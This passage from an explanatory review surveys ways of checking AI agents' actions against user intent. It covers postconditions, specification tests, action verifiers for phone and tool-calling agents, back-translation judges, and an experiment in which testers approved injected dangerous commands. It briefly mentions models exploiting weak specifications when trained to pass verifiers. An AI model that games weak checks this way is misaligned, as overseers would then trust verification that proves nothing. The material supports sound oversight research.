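for account in after:
    assert account in before
```

The first loop checks that every account that must be deleted is gone and that every other account remains. The second checks that no accounts were added or changed. Query B passes, but query A fails because customer 4 is still in the table. If the third line returned False, query A would pass and query B would fail.

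The author has to make this choice. Without the second and third lines, Python would stop with an error at customer 4 because it can't compare a missing value with a date. A postcondition in SQL could hide the problem. If it only required that a search for accounts with "last_order < DATE '2026-01-01'" return nothing, the search would skip customer 4, just as query A does.

If a model writes the postcondition, "return True" is still only its guess about what the manager wants. But the guess is now on its own line, so the system can ask about it. The cutoff date is another visible guess.

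The postcondition covers only the accounts table. Some databases automatically delete related records along with an account, so a query could pass the check and still erase years of order history. If the check runs after the deletion is permanent, it can detect damage but not prevent it. The shop could instead run the query inside a database transaction, check the result, and make the deletion permanent only if every assertion holds.

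### Testing the specification itself

A specification can contain mistakes, so it needs tests of its own. Lahiri describes a way to test a specification *S* using only a set *T* of correct input-output pairs (*i*, *o*), without any program.

- *S* is sound on *T* if it accepts every pair (*i*, *o*).
- To measure completeness, software replaces each correct output *o* with an altered output *o*′. The score is the share of altered pairs (*i*, *o*′) that *S* rejects.

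The next table applies this to the four sample customers, assuming the manager wants customer 4 removed. It compares the Python postcondition with the weaker rule that no remaining account has an order date before 1 January.

| Accounts that remain | Weaker rule | Python postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| 2, 3 and 4 | accepts | rejects |
| 3 | accepts | rejects |
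| none | accepts | rejects |
| 1, 2 and 3 | rejects | rejects |

Both specifications are sound on this example, but the weaker rule rejects only one of the four altered outputs, a completeness score of 25%. The Python postcondition scores 100%. If a manager wanted to keep customer 4, the correct output would be 2, 3 and 4, and the same postcondition would be unsound. The correct examples therefore have to come from the user or someone who knows what the user wants. They also have to include a customer with no orders, or the test can't distinguish the two versions of the postcondition.

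The "common elements" contract, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong" although an empty list satisfies it, fails the same kind of test. In simplified form, its main condition was the first of these two lines:

```text
x in result  ==>   x in a and x in b
x in result  <==>  x in a and x in b
```

The arrow "==>" means "if the left side is true, so is the right". It restricts only the elements that are in the result, so an empty list satisfies it. The two-way arrow "<==>" also requires every shared element to appear in the result. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3. When the software replaces that output with an empty list, only the two-way version rejects it. Across the whole set of specifications, such tests also exposed five problems that human reviewers had missed: three wrong labels and two specifications that copy-and-paste errors had made inconsistent.

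A high completeness score means little if the altered outputs are too easy to reject. Lahiri notes that these outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. A request may also allow several correct outputs, so an altered output isn't always wrong.

### Experiments with model-written specifications

Lahiri reports an early experiment in which language models wrote postconditions for programs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught about one bug in eight, including some that an established tool, Daikon, missed. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that better models write better specifications.

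Later systems divide the work into smaller steps. In *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026), a model first writes the top level of a specification and leaves the details as descriptions in ordinary language. The model then formalises these descriptions one at a time. After each step, an SMT solver checks whether the unfinished specification could still fit the user's examples.

One of their examples is a puzzle about placing a bomb in a grid so that it destroys every wall. Suppose the model writes that a row number *x* is valid if 0 ≤ *x* < *n*, where *n* is the number of rows. This counts rows from 0, as programmers usually do, but the puzzle counts them from 1. In the user's example, a grid with one row has the answer *x* = 1, and 0 ≤ 1 < 1 is false. The solver can therefore reject the definition before the model has formalised what "destroys every wall" means.

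Lee and Heo compared Expecto with an older tool that asks for the whole specification at once. All the systems used GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model, and the older tool's results are for its more detailed prompt. Lee and Heo use "sound" and "complete" the opposite way round from Lahiri, so the table uses "too strict" for specifications that reject correct outputs and "too weak" for those that accept too many wrong ones.

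| Benchmark | System | Neither fault | Too weak | Too strict | Both faults or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, 164 short tasks | Expecto | 103 | 42 | 15 | 4 |
| | older tool | 86 | 14 | 17 | 47 |
| APPS, 127 contest problems | Expecto | 59 | 51 | 11 | 6 |
| | older tool | 24 | 17 | 61 | 25 |
| Defects4J, 501 Java methods | Expecto | 42 | 401 | 24 | 34 |
| | older tool | 6 | 224 | 53 | 218 |

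On the first two benchmarks, a specification counted as strong enough if it rejected more than half of the altered outputs, which the researchers made by shuffling correct outputs among different inputs. Many of these were probably easier to reject than realistic mistakes. Expecto also had three correct examples for each problem. Without them, its successes on APPS fell from 59 to 40, so even a few examples from the user help considerably.

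The Defects4J result is the most relevant to checking real code. A specification succeeded if it accepted the program's behaviour in all the passing tests and exposed the bug in at least one failing test. Expecto produced such a specification for 42 of 501 methods, or 8%. For another 80%, the specification accepted the correct behaviour but missed the bug, so a program that passes it could easily still be faulty. This result isn't comparable with the earlier figure of one in eight, because it counts methods and one bug can involve several methods. The model's input also included each method's source code, so the model may have copied some errors into the specifications.

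One success involved a method that counts the ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Its documentation warns that results may be too large to store when *n* is above 66. Expecto included this limit in its specification and exposed the bug. The older tool's simpler prompt produced only the condition that the result must be at least 1.

#### Specifications tested with real mistakes

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic wrong answers. It took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where contestants can try to break each other's solutions with difficult inputs called hacks. A successful hack makes a program that had passed the official tests give a wrong answer, which a good specification has to reject.

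The researchers use the example of finding the first position of the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from 0, the answer is 1. A specification that only requires the program to return a position containing 20 would also accept 3.

AI agents wrote specifications in Verus and could run the verifier on three sample cases. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. The researchers then tested each specification on hidden cases with valid and invalid inputs and right and wrong answers.

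| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Three open-weight models | 24.8% to 31.8% | 21.5% to 25.5% |

Almost 19% of all GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every case they should have but also accepted something wrong. Tests with only correct examples would have missed these faults. Many of the open-weight models' failures were syntax errors, which are less dangerous because the verifier reports them, so nobody mistakes the specification for a working check. Newer models probably score higher.

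Writing the program was often easier than specifying it. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 153 (82%) of 187 problems in Python for which it had written a faulty specification. Each input to these problems had only one right answer. Testing the programs against those specifications could block correct programs or miss wrong ones.

Asking a model to review the specification removes only some of the risk. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that compiled but were wrong, it approved 49 (26%). This fits the wider finding that models tend to miss their own mistakes.

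#### An audit of proved programs

Even a successful proof may show that a program meets the wrong specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write programs and prove that each met its specification. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

The researchers then inspected five random successes for each language and data source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, including some written by people, and another 15% were poor translations, mostly from one formal language into another. So in roughly a quarter of the inspected cases, the proof was valid but didn't establish what the original task intended.

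The audit covered only about a hundred programs, so these percentages are rough. They also describe only tasks that a model solved. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so faulty specifications may be less common in the benchmark as a whole. But users would face the same bias, because they would also mainly see programs that passed. Training models to pass the verifier may make the problem worse, since it can reward exploiting a weak specification.

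### Checking a phone agent's actions before they take effect

An agent that operates apps needs a specification for a series of actions. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriSafe Agent, a system that creates a specification for each request. It checks an agent that taps and types in phone apps as a person would.

The researchers use the request "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", with the instruction to do nothing if the restaurant isn't available at that time. A model translates it into Horn clauses, which are rules with a list of conditions and a single conclusion. In simplified form, they are:

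```text
name = "R" and date = today and time < 19:00 and available = true
    → Reserve

Reserve and success = true
    → Done

name = "R" and date = today and time < 19:00 and available ≠ true
    → Done
```

The first rule gives the conditions for making the reservation. The other two describe the ways the task can end, with a confirmed booking or with no table available. The system then works as follows:

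1. The app's developer declares which values matter, such as the restaurant's name, and which buttons change them. The model may use only these values in its rules.
2. Software checks the rules for syntax errors and mismatched types, such as a name "greater than 100". A model translates the rules back into ordinary language, and another compares this text with the request.
3. When the agent taps a button, the developer's code intercepts the tap and reports which values would change. The button's normal code has not yet run.
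4. A verifier checks the conditions against the new values. A value that the app hasn't reported counts as undefined, and any condition on it is false.
5. If an ordinary action breaks a condition, the agent receives a warning but can repeat the action and continue. If the action would complete a goal such as Reserve, the verifier blocks it until every condition holds.

Suppose the agent opens the page for restaurant S. The condition on the name fails, and the agent gets a warning. If it still taps the reserve button, the verifier blocks the tap and lists the conditions that don't hold. The warnings need to be optional because a correct sequence of actions can break a condition temporarily. For example, an agent that has to buy three apples may first put one in the basket, then two.

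The rules also contain assumptions. The request doesn't mention a date, but the rules require today's, and they would allow a table at 10 in the morning. The third rule could also end the task too early. If the agent tries 18:00 and finds it full, all the conditions for "Done" hold, even if a table is free at 18:30. The verifier would apply these rules exactly as written, so it would also enforce any misreading of the request they contain.

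### VeriSafe Agent's results and costs

Lee, Im and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 300 instructions in 18 popular apps. For 150 instructions, the recorded actions did what the user asked. For the other 150, they changed a detail of the instruction so that it no longer matched the actions. For example, they replaced a request to look at top-selling books with one for newly released books.

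At its best, VeriSafe Agent gave the right verdict in 98.33% of cases, falsely rejecting four correct sequences (2.7%) and falsely accepting one wrong sequence (0.7%). That result assumes the system already has a list of relevant values from earlier successful tasks. Without that list, it was right in 94.3% of cases, which is closer to how it would perform on a new kind of request.

Half of the test cases were wrong, far more than in ordinary use. If an agent made a mistake in 5% of its tasks and the best error rates stayed the same, about a third of the system's objections would be false alarms. The altered instructions were also clear, so the experiment doesn't measure how the system handles ambiguous requests.

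The main alternative was a "reflection agent", a second model that reviews each action. On 25 difficult instructions and their altered versions, a reviewer that judged actions in advance falsely rejected 60% of the correct sequences. These instructions took an average of 19 steps, and the reviewer could make a mistake at each one. VeriSafe Agent instead interprets the request once and then applies fixed rules.

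VeriSafe Agent's feedback also helped the agent complete tasks. The agent completed 10 of the 25 difficult tasks on its own, 19 with VeriSafe Agent, and 23 when the system also had the list from earlier tasks. Neither type of reflection agent helped it complete any of the 15 tasks it had failed. When asked to upvote a Reddit comment without help, the agent kept tapping the button on and off because it didn't recognize that it had already voted.

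The extra computing cost stays almost the same however many steps a task has, whereas reviewing every action with a model roughly doubles the agent's cost. The larger burden is on app developers, who have to write code for each state, meaning a group of related values such as the details of a reservation. The researchers estimate 5 to 10 lines per state, though elsewhere they say 10 lines per app. They had no access to the commercial apps' source code, so they labelled the screens by hand themselves. The experiment therefore didn't test how well ordinary developers would choose and maintain the values.

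Choosing values that are too detailed causes false rejections, while choosing ones that are too coarse causes false acceptances. For example, if a restaurant app doesn't report the number of guests, no rule can prevent a booking for two when the user asked for four.

Some parts of the check also depend on models. The agent marks which actions would complete a goal, so if it fails to mark a payment, it may get only a warning. The system compares names using a model that scores text similarity, and it accepts scores above 0.7. This lets "Jan 01" match "January 1st", but two branches of the same restaurant might match too. A wrong condition can stop a task permanently, because the verifier never reverses a rejection.

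### Later systems that check tool calls

Many newer agents call software tools directly instead of tapping buttons on a screen. This makes checking easier, because each call already includes the function's name and arguments, and app developers don't need to add code to every screen. Google's Sapien system, described in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), turns each request into a policy that specifies which calls the agent may make and in what order.

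For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices. It may then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears in the list. A fixed list of permitted tools couldn't express this rule, because nobody knows the amount until the agent has read the invoice. Sapien records the results of earlier calls and uses them to check later ones. For conditions that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, it asks a judge model a narrow yes/no question.

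The policies rarely stopped the agent from doing its job. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks, agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer tasks than agents without it, depending on the model. On 20 longer tasks, each run with four models, agents completed 43 of 80 attempts with Sapien and 45 of 80 without it. The models included Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so these results are much more current than VeriSafe Agent's.

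When Sapien blocked valid actions, it was often because the model had written the policy before seeing the data. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the request, but the database had "London Luxury". Another blocked a change to a rent payment because the user called it a "standing order" but the bank's software stored it as a single payment. Other policies omitted a tool that the agent needed to look something up.

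Sapien doesn't check whether the request expresses what the user wants. If the user names the wrong file, the policy allows the agent to delete it. A vague request also produces a broad policy. Tiffany and colleagues leave such errors to a separate confirmation step.

Other systems enforce an organisation's standing rules. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts formal rules from documents such as an airline's cancellation policy, and people correct them once, for use in all later tasks. An agent then writes a plan for each request, and Dafny checks the plan against the rules before the agent calls any tool. In one example, the plan cancels a booking made within the last 24 hours but never checks whether the passenger has already flown. Dafny rejects the plan, and the agent has to repair it.

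A monitor also checks each call as the agent works. On 207 tasks, no agent broke a rule, while the best alternative methods reached at most 93% compliance. Perfect compliance is expected because the monitor blocks any call that would break one of the rules used for scoring, so the number of tasks completed is more informative. Agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternatives, because the plan showed them what to do after a blocked call. However, an agent that follows every airline rule can still cancel the wrong booking.

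These checks need facts from a reliable source. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the software takes them from the organisation's own records, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has approved. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that checks recorded facts with code and uses a model to estimate whether the conversation meets the remaining conditions. Across eleven agents, the system consistently improved performance on telecom tasks and the BFCL function-calling benchmark, but results on airline tasks were mixed.

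A system can also inspect the result after each action. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, in which the user edits a list of what should change and what must stay the same. To postpone a meeting by a day, for example, the agent has to change the calendar entry and the team announcement but leave a flight booking alone. A separate model then compares new screenshots with the list. The app's developer doesn't have to add any code, and the list can cover side effects that a request rarely mentions, such as the loss of order history in the deletion example. But because the comparison comes after the action, it is in time to correct a calendar entry but too late to recall an announcement that colleagues have already read.

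## Translating the formal action back into words

A specification extracted from a request can contain a misreading, and a shop manager who can't read SQL probably can't read a postcondition either. Back-translation puts the query or postcondition into ordinary language. Researchers have built two kinds of automatic check on this idea. Their experiments give conflicting results on whether back-translation works better than a direct judge, a single model call that compares the request with the formal text.

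### Describing the action without seeing the request

According to *claimcheck*, the request can bias a direct judge. If the request is to sort a list, for example, the judge may assume that the specification covers this fully and miss that the output doesn't have to contain the input's items. The paper's tool, also called claimcheck, therefore divides the work between two model calls:

1. A describer reads the formal text and any definitions it needs, but not the request. It writes down in ordinary language what the text guarantees.
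2. A judge model reads the request and the description, but not the formal text. It decides whether they express the same guarantee and names any discrepancy.

In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the contract required the result to contain everything except the last element. The describer put this requirement into words, and the judge flagged that it removed the wrong element. Dafny's verifier couldn't catch the mistake because code that drops the last element satisfies the contract.

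Suppose a model answers the manager's deletion request with query A. The describer sees only the query and the table's columns, and writes: "Deletes every account whose most recent order was before 1 January 2026. Accounts with no recorded order stay." The judge compares this with the request, "Delete the accounts of customers who have not ordered since January." The request covers customers who have never ordered, but the query keeps their accounts, so the judge should report a mismatch. If the manager wanted to keep those customers, the report would be a false rejection, but it would still raise the question of whether to delete their accounts.

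The check depends on the second sentence of the description. To write it, the describer has to know how SQL treats missing values, because Query A doesn't handle them explicitly. Without that sentence, the description sounds much like the request, and the judge would probably accept it. The faulty condition "last_order = NULL" is even harder to describe correctly. A describer could easily write "or has no recorded order", even though the database doesn't evaluate the condition that way.

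*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* reports a similar case in Java. A model had to formalize the statement that, after an insertion into a list, the element at the chosen position equals the inserted element. Its version crashed if the inserted element was null, Java's marker for a missing value. The description didn't mention the crash, and the judge gave it a perfect score. The researchers' system caught the problem only because it also ran the code on generated inputs.

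### claimcheck's benchmark and results

The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs, each containing a request and a formal text. In 362 pairs, the formal text is a Dafny contract for a small textbook program. In the rest, it is a theorem statement from a university mathematics competition, written in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, three languages for mathematics that a computer can check.

The researchers made the unfaithful pairs by altering one side of a correct pair. A judge could do well on such data just by spotting which texts look edited, so the researchers also rewrote 1,029 formal texts without changing their meaning. These pairs still count as faithful. The table shows versions of a program that swaps two integers.

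| Version | Request | Contract | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | swap the integers | x and y exchange values | faithful |
| Altered contract | swap the integers | x and y keep their values | unfaithful |
| Altered request | copy the second integer into the first | x and y exchange values | unfaithful |
| Harmless rewrite | swap the integers | the original two conditions, joined by "and" | faithful |

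The researchers used Dafny and Lean to prove that each rewrite in those languages was equivalent to its original. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used only rules that preserve the meaning of any statement, such as adding a double negation.

Each method's score is its macro recall, the average of the share of faithful pairs it accepts and the share of unfaithful pairs it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in every method.

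| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Direct judge with extra guidance | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

The extra guidance lists harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. Because claimcheck's judge receives the same list, the fairer comparison is with the direct judge that also has it. claimcheck gains 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points over that judge.

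Most of the gain comes from fewer false rejections. The better-informed direct judge accepted between 66.5% and 85.6% of the faithful pairs, depending on the language, and claimcheck accepted between 77.8% and 91.7%. On Dafny, claimcheck also caught slightly more of the unfaithful pairs. On Lean, however, it caught only 88.4% of them, compared with 95.9% for the direct judge, so it made nearly three times as many false acceptances. For a command that deletes accounts, those extra false acceptances could outweigh the higher average score.

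False alarms would still be common in ordinary use. If 5% of contracts were wrong and the Dafny error rates stayed the same, about 37% of claimcheck's objections would be right, compared with about 25% for the better-informed direct judge.

Tests of altered versions of the method support the argument about bias. When the describer could read the request, the share of unfaithful pairs that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, and macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Showing the judge the formal text as well as the description lowered macro recall by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mainly because the judge then rejected more faithful pairs. Removing the description from that version lowered it by another 2.8 to 6.0 points.

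The benefit of back-translation depends heavily on the judge. The researchers tried three other judges in the version where the judge also sees the formal text. With gpt-5.6-luna, back-translation raised macro recall from 61–69% for a direct judge to 82–88%. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored 91.4–94.8% as a direct judge. Back-translation added 0.6 to 3.9 points, which brought it within a point of Gemini's score as a better-informed direct judge in every language. Gemini's single call also beat the full claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three of the four languages, so switching to a better judge can help more than adding a describer. The researchers didn't test these judges in the stronger version, where the judge sees only the description, so back-translation may still have a small advantage there.

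The benchmark is also easier than real use. Each formal text is a single contract or theorem, short enough to take in at once. All the defects are artificial, and many are obvious. For example, 92% of the unfaithful statements in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq simply negate the original. An earlier version included SQL queries, but the published one doesn't, so there is no score for queries such as A and B.

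### Formalizing the description again

claimcheck's verdict still comes from a model that compares two English texts. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, instead have a solver compare two formulas:

1. A model translates a text into a logical formula.
2. A new model call, which sees the formula but not the text, describes the formula in ordinary language.
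3. Another call translates only the description into a second formula.
4. An SMT solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are, the text passes.

Checking only that the second formula is well formed would be a much weaker test. *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) examined 322 mathematical statements that models had translated into Lean from other formal languages. Lean accepted all of them as well formed, but the researchers could prove only 174 (54%) equivalent to the reference statement. The proof search was limited, so some of the others may also be equivalent.

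Amrollahi and colleagues tested their method on 227 rules from Texas law, 150 about traffic and 77 about hunting, fishing and wildlife. They ran everything once with Claude Opus 4.6 and once with GPT-5.2. Both models had to use a fixed vocabulary of logical terms, such as one for a vehicle's speed at a given time.

When the two formulas differ, a model reads the rule, both formulas and the description, and identifies the first step that lost or changed the meaning. The system redoes that step using the model's explanation, then repeats the later steps. It attempts this repair up to three times.

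The researchers tested whether the solver's verdict is evidence of faithfulness by having a separate, much smaller language model compare each original rule with its description. They counted a pair as "drift" when this model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory.

| Rules and model | Passed at first | Passed after repair | Drift among rules that passed | Drift among rules that failed |
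|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

After repair, drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among the rules that failed as among those that passed, but few rules still failed. For example, the 45.5% drift rate for Claude on wildlife law is five rules out of 11. The results from before repair are more informative because the groups are larger. Before repair, drift affected 47 of 195 failing cases (24%) and 39 of 258 passing ones (15%). This suggests a real but modest link between drift and failure, although the model that measured drift is itself unreliable on legal text.

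Repair worked best when the diagnosis was good. GPT-5.2 located the fault in the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic law and 97% on wildlife law, mostly because it was prompted to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, 90.7% of the traffic rules and 94.7% of the wildlife rules passed.

A higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that the first formula, the one a user would rely on, has improved. Claude blamed the description or the second formula in about three quarters of its diagnoses on traffic law and two thirds of those on wildlife law. Repairing either of these changes the check but not the first formula.

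One of the researchers judged whether 25 of Claude's formulas were faithful, without knowing the solver's verdicts. One of the 14 that had passed contained a minor fault, as did three of the 11 that had failed. The other eight failing formulas were faithful, so rejecting them would have been a mistake. The sample contained only four faults, so any error rates drawn from it are very rough.

### How both formalizations can share a misreading

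The solver compares the two formulas with each other, but not with the original text. Suppose the manager wants customers who have never ordered to be removed. The same method could then go wrong in two ways:

| Step | Misread request | Careless description |
|---|---|---|
| First query | A, which keeps these customers | B, which removes them |
| Description | "Delete accounts with a last order before 1 January. Keep accounts with no orders." | "Delete accounts with a last order before 1 January." |
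| Second query | A | A |
| Solver's verdict | equivalent | not equivalent |
| Result | false acceptance | false rejection |

In the first case, the misreading happens before the check begins. The describer's account of query A is accurate, and the next model call accurately translates it back into query A, so the mistake remains. Unlike the correlated errors discussed earlier, this failure can happen even if the models share no weakness. A judge that compared the description with the request, as claimcheck's does, could detect the misreading.

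Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that if the first translation drops a condition, the description will lack it too, and the second translation will probably repeat the omission. Across their experiments, about 16% of the rules that passed still showed drift.

The check may still predict faithfulness because difficult texts tend to cause errors at several steps. The researchers found 26 rules that, in at least one test, none of their repair methods could fix. Some had exceptions, which the description turned into positive statements, so the second formula reversed their meaning. Others nested "and" and "or", had a limit that depended on another value, or needed a concept missing from the vocabulary. A failed check is therefore a reason to look closely at a request, but the first formalization may still be correct.

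### Clover's detection rates

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system, shows how much a lenient judge can miss. It used GPT-4 to check 60 small Dafny programs, each with code, a contract and a docstring (a short description of what the program should do). In one of its six checks, GPT-4 described the contract without seeing the docstring, then decided whether its description matched the docstring. In another, GPT-4 wrote a new contract from the docstring, and Dafny tried to prove it equivalent to the existing one.

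| Programs | Rejected after comparing descriptions | Rejected after comparing contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 correct | 0 | 9 |
| 60 with an altered docstring | 42 | 57 |
| 60 with a weakened contract | 24 | 60 |
| 60 with altered code and contract | 42 | 60 |

The table leaves out a fourth set of incorrect programs, in which the researchers weakened the docstring and the contract together, because the two often still agree.

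Comparing descriptions caused no false rejections but missed 60% of the weakened contracts. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information as long as the descriptions didn't contradict each other. This is a serious weakness for checking actions, since the error in query A is also an omission.

Allowing more attempts weakened the check, which is the danger of retries described earlier. When a program could pass on any of ten tries, the check rejected only 13 of the 60 weakened contracts.

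Comparing contracts worked better for two reasons. Dafny accepts two contracts only if it can prove them equivalent, so an omission in one of them leads to a rejection. The new contract is also written from the docstring, not from a description of the old contract, so it doesn't repeat the old contract's mistakes. It also caused nine false rejections, mostly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. All six checks together accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 incorrect ones.

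### Mathesis, where the direct judge scored higher

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared back-translation with a direct judge on mistakes that models had actually made. Models translated problems from China's university entrance exam into Lean, and people labelled the results. In one of the serious errors, the task was to prove that a sequence is arithmetic, meaning that it rises or falls by equal steps, but the Lean statement already assumed this.

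The researchers used the model DeepSeek-V3 for every method. They reported precision, the share of accepted statements that are faithful, and recall, the share of faithful statements that the method accepts. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accepted per 100 faithful statements in the sample |
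|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 | 100 faithful, 37 unfaithful |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 | 50 faithful, 4 unfaithful |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 | 89 faithful, 6 unfaithful |

Back-translation had the lowest F1 because it rejected half of the faithful statements, but it accepted only about a tenth as many unfaithful statements as the direct judge. It might be preferable when a system can easily generate another attempt, especially for an action that is hard to undo.

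F1 also doesn't count correct rejections of unfaithful statements. If 73% of the sample was faithful, a judge that accepted everything would have the same precision, recall and F1 as the direct judge. Its macro recall would be 50%.

LeanScorer, the researchers' own method, checks Lean statements without back-translation. One model call splits the problem into its conditions and conclusions, and another compares each with the Lean statement. A single major inconsistency reduces the score to zero. Even so, LeanScorer sometimes passed statements whose conclusion was just "True", which is trivial to prove and leaves out what the problem asked.

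### Comparing the texts clause by clause

Monty, the system in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, formalizes statements about Java methods and verifies the results using back-translation and a similar clause-by-clause comparison. A judge checks whether the back-translated description covers every clause of the original statement and whether it adds anything unjustified, then gives a score from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a perfect match. Monty averages eight such scores and rejects the formalization if the average is below 0.6.

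In the list insertion example, one candidate required the position to be less than the length of the list. Java also allows insertion at the end, where the position equals the length. The judge scored the candidate 0.525 for missing this case, so Monty rejected it.

The researchers compared five ways of scoring the candidates on 541 tasks, with the open-weight model GPT-oss. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

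| Method | Sees details of the code | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | yes | 0.622 |
| Back-translation, one question about equivalence | no | 0.610 |
| Back-translation, tests whether each text implies the other | no | 0.608 |
| Back-translation, clause by clause | no | 0.618 |
| Back-translation, clause by clause | yes | 0.659 |

None of these methods separated correct candidates from incorrect ones well. Back-translation scored higher than the direct judge only when the judge compared individual clauses and also had details of the code, such as the method's documentation. The best method also varied. On 39 human-written statements, the test of mutual implication scored 0.737 and the full clausal method scored 0.664.

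Monty's overall results are better because it also tests candidates on generated inputs and can ask the user to choose between two candidates. On the main set of 416 tasks, 85.3% of GPT-oss's first answers were right, compared with 92.8% of the answers Monty returned. With Claude Opus 4.8, on a smaller set, accuracy rose only from 90.6% to 92.6%. The experiment simulated the user with a program that knew the right answer, so real users might help less.

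### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics the studies use. A direct judge that accepts nearly everything can do well on F1 but does badly on macro recall. The findings of Yu and colleagues and of *claimcheck* therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest.

The judges also made opposite kinds of mistakes. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 accepted descriptions that left out important conditions. DeepSeek-V3 rejected half of the faithful statements after back-translation. The models in early versions of Monty were similarly strict and objected to harmless differences in wording. claimcheck's judge had a list of differences to ignore, which probably helped it avoid this problem. The same list raised the direct judge's score by 3 to 5 points, so some of the differences between studies may come from their prompts rather than from back-translation.

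The kind of error also affects how well back-translation works. Negating a theorem obviously changes its description, but a model's own mistakes are often small, such as a sum that starts at the wrong term. A description can omit a detail like that, which a judge reading the formal text directly could still see. Back-translation would therefore have a larger advantage on claimcheck's artificial defects than on real ones, which fits Monty's weaker results. But this doesn't explain why back-translation accepted so few of the unfaithful statements in Yu and colleagues' test, where the errors were also real. A strict judge is a more likely explanation there.

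## Experiments on whether people catch errors when asked to confirm

A judge model can compare a description with the request, but only the user knows what they meant. Many systems therefore ask the user to confirm an action before it runs, which helps only if people notice errors. Researchers have tested whether they do by showing people the raw action, an explanation of it, a plan, or a concrete example of what it would do.

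### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement about the company's coding agent, describes the largest experiment, in which the agent asked 1,053 paid professional testers to approve raw commands as they worked. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a confirmation prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

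Anthropic also gave the same commands to its action classifier. The table combines the verdicts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%, so the testers added very little. They blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the two checks tend to miss the same commands.

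The testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits the problem of rare errors, because someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands has little reason to study the next one. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the early and late groups may also have differed in other ways.

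The testers worked in an artificial codebase, where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its classifier blocked in this experiment.

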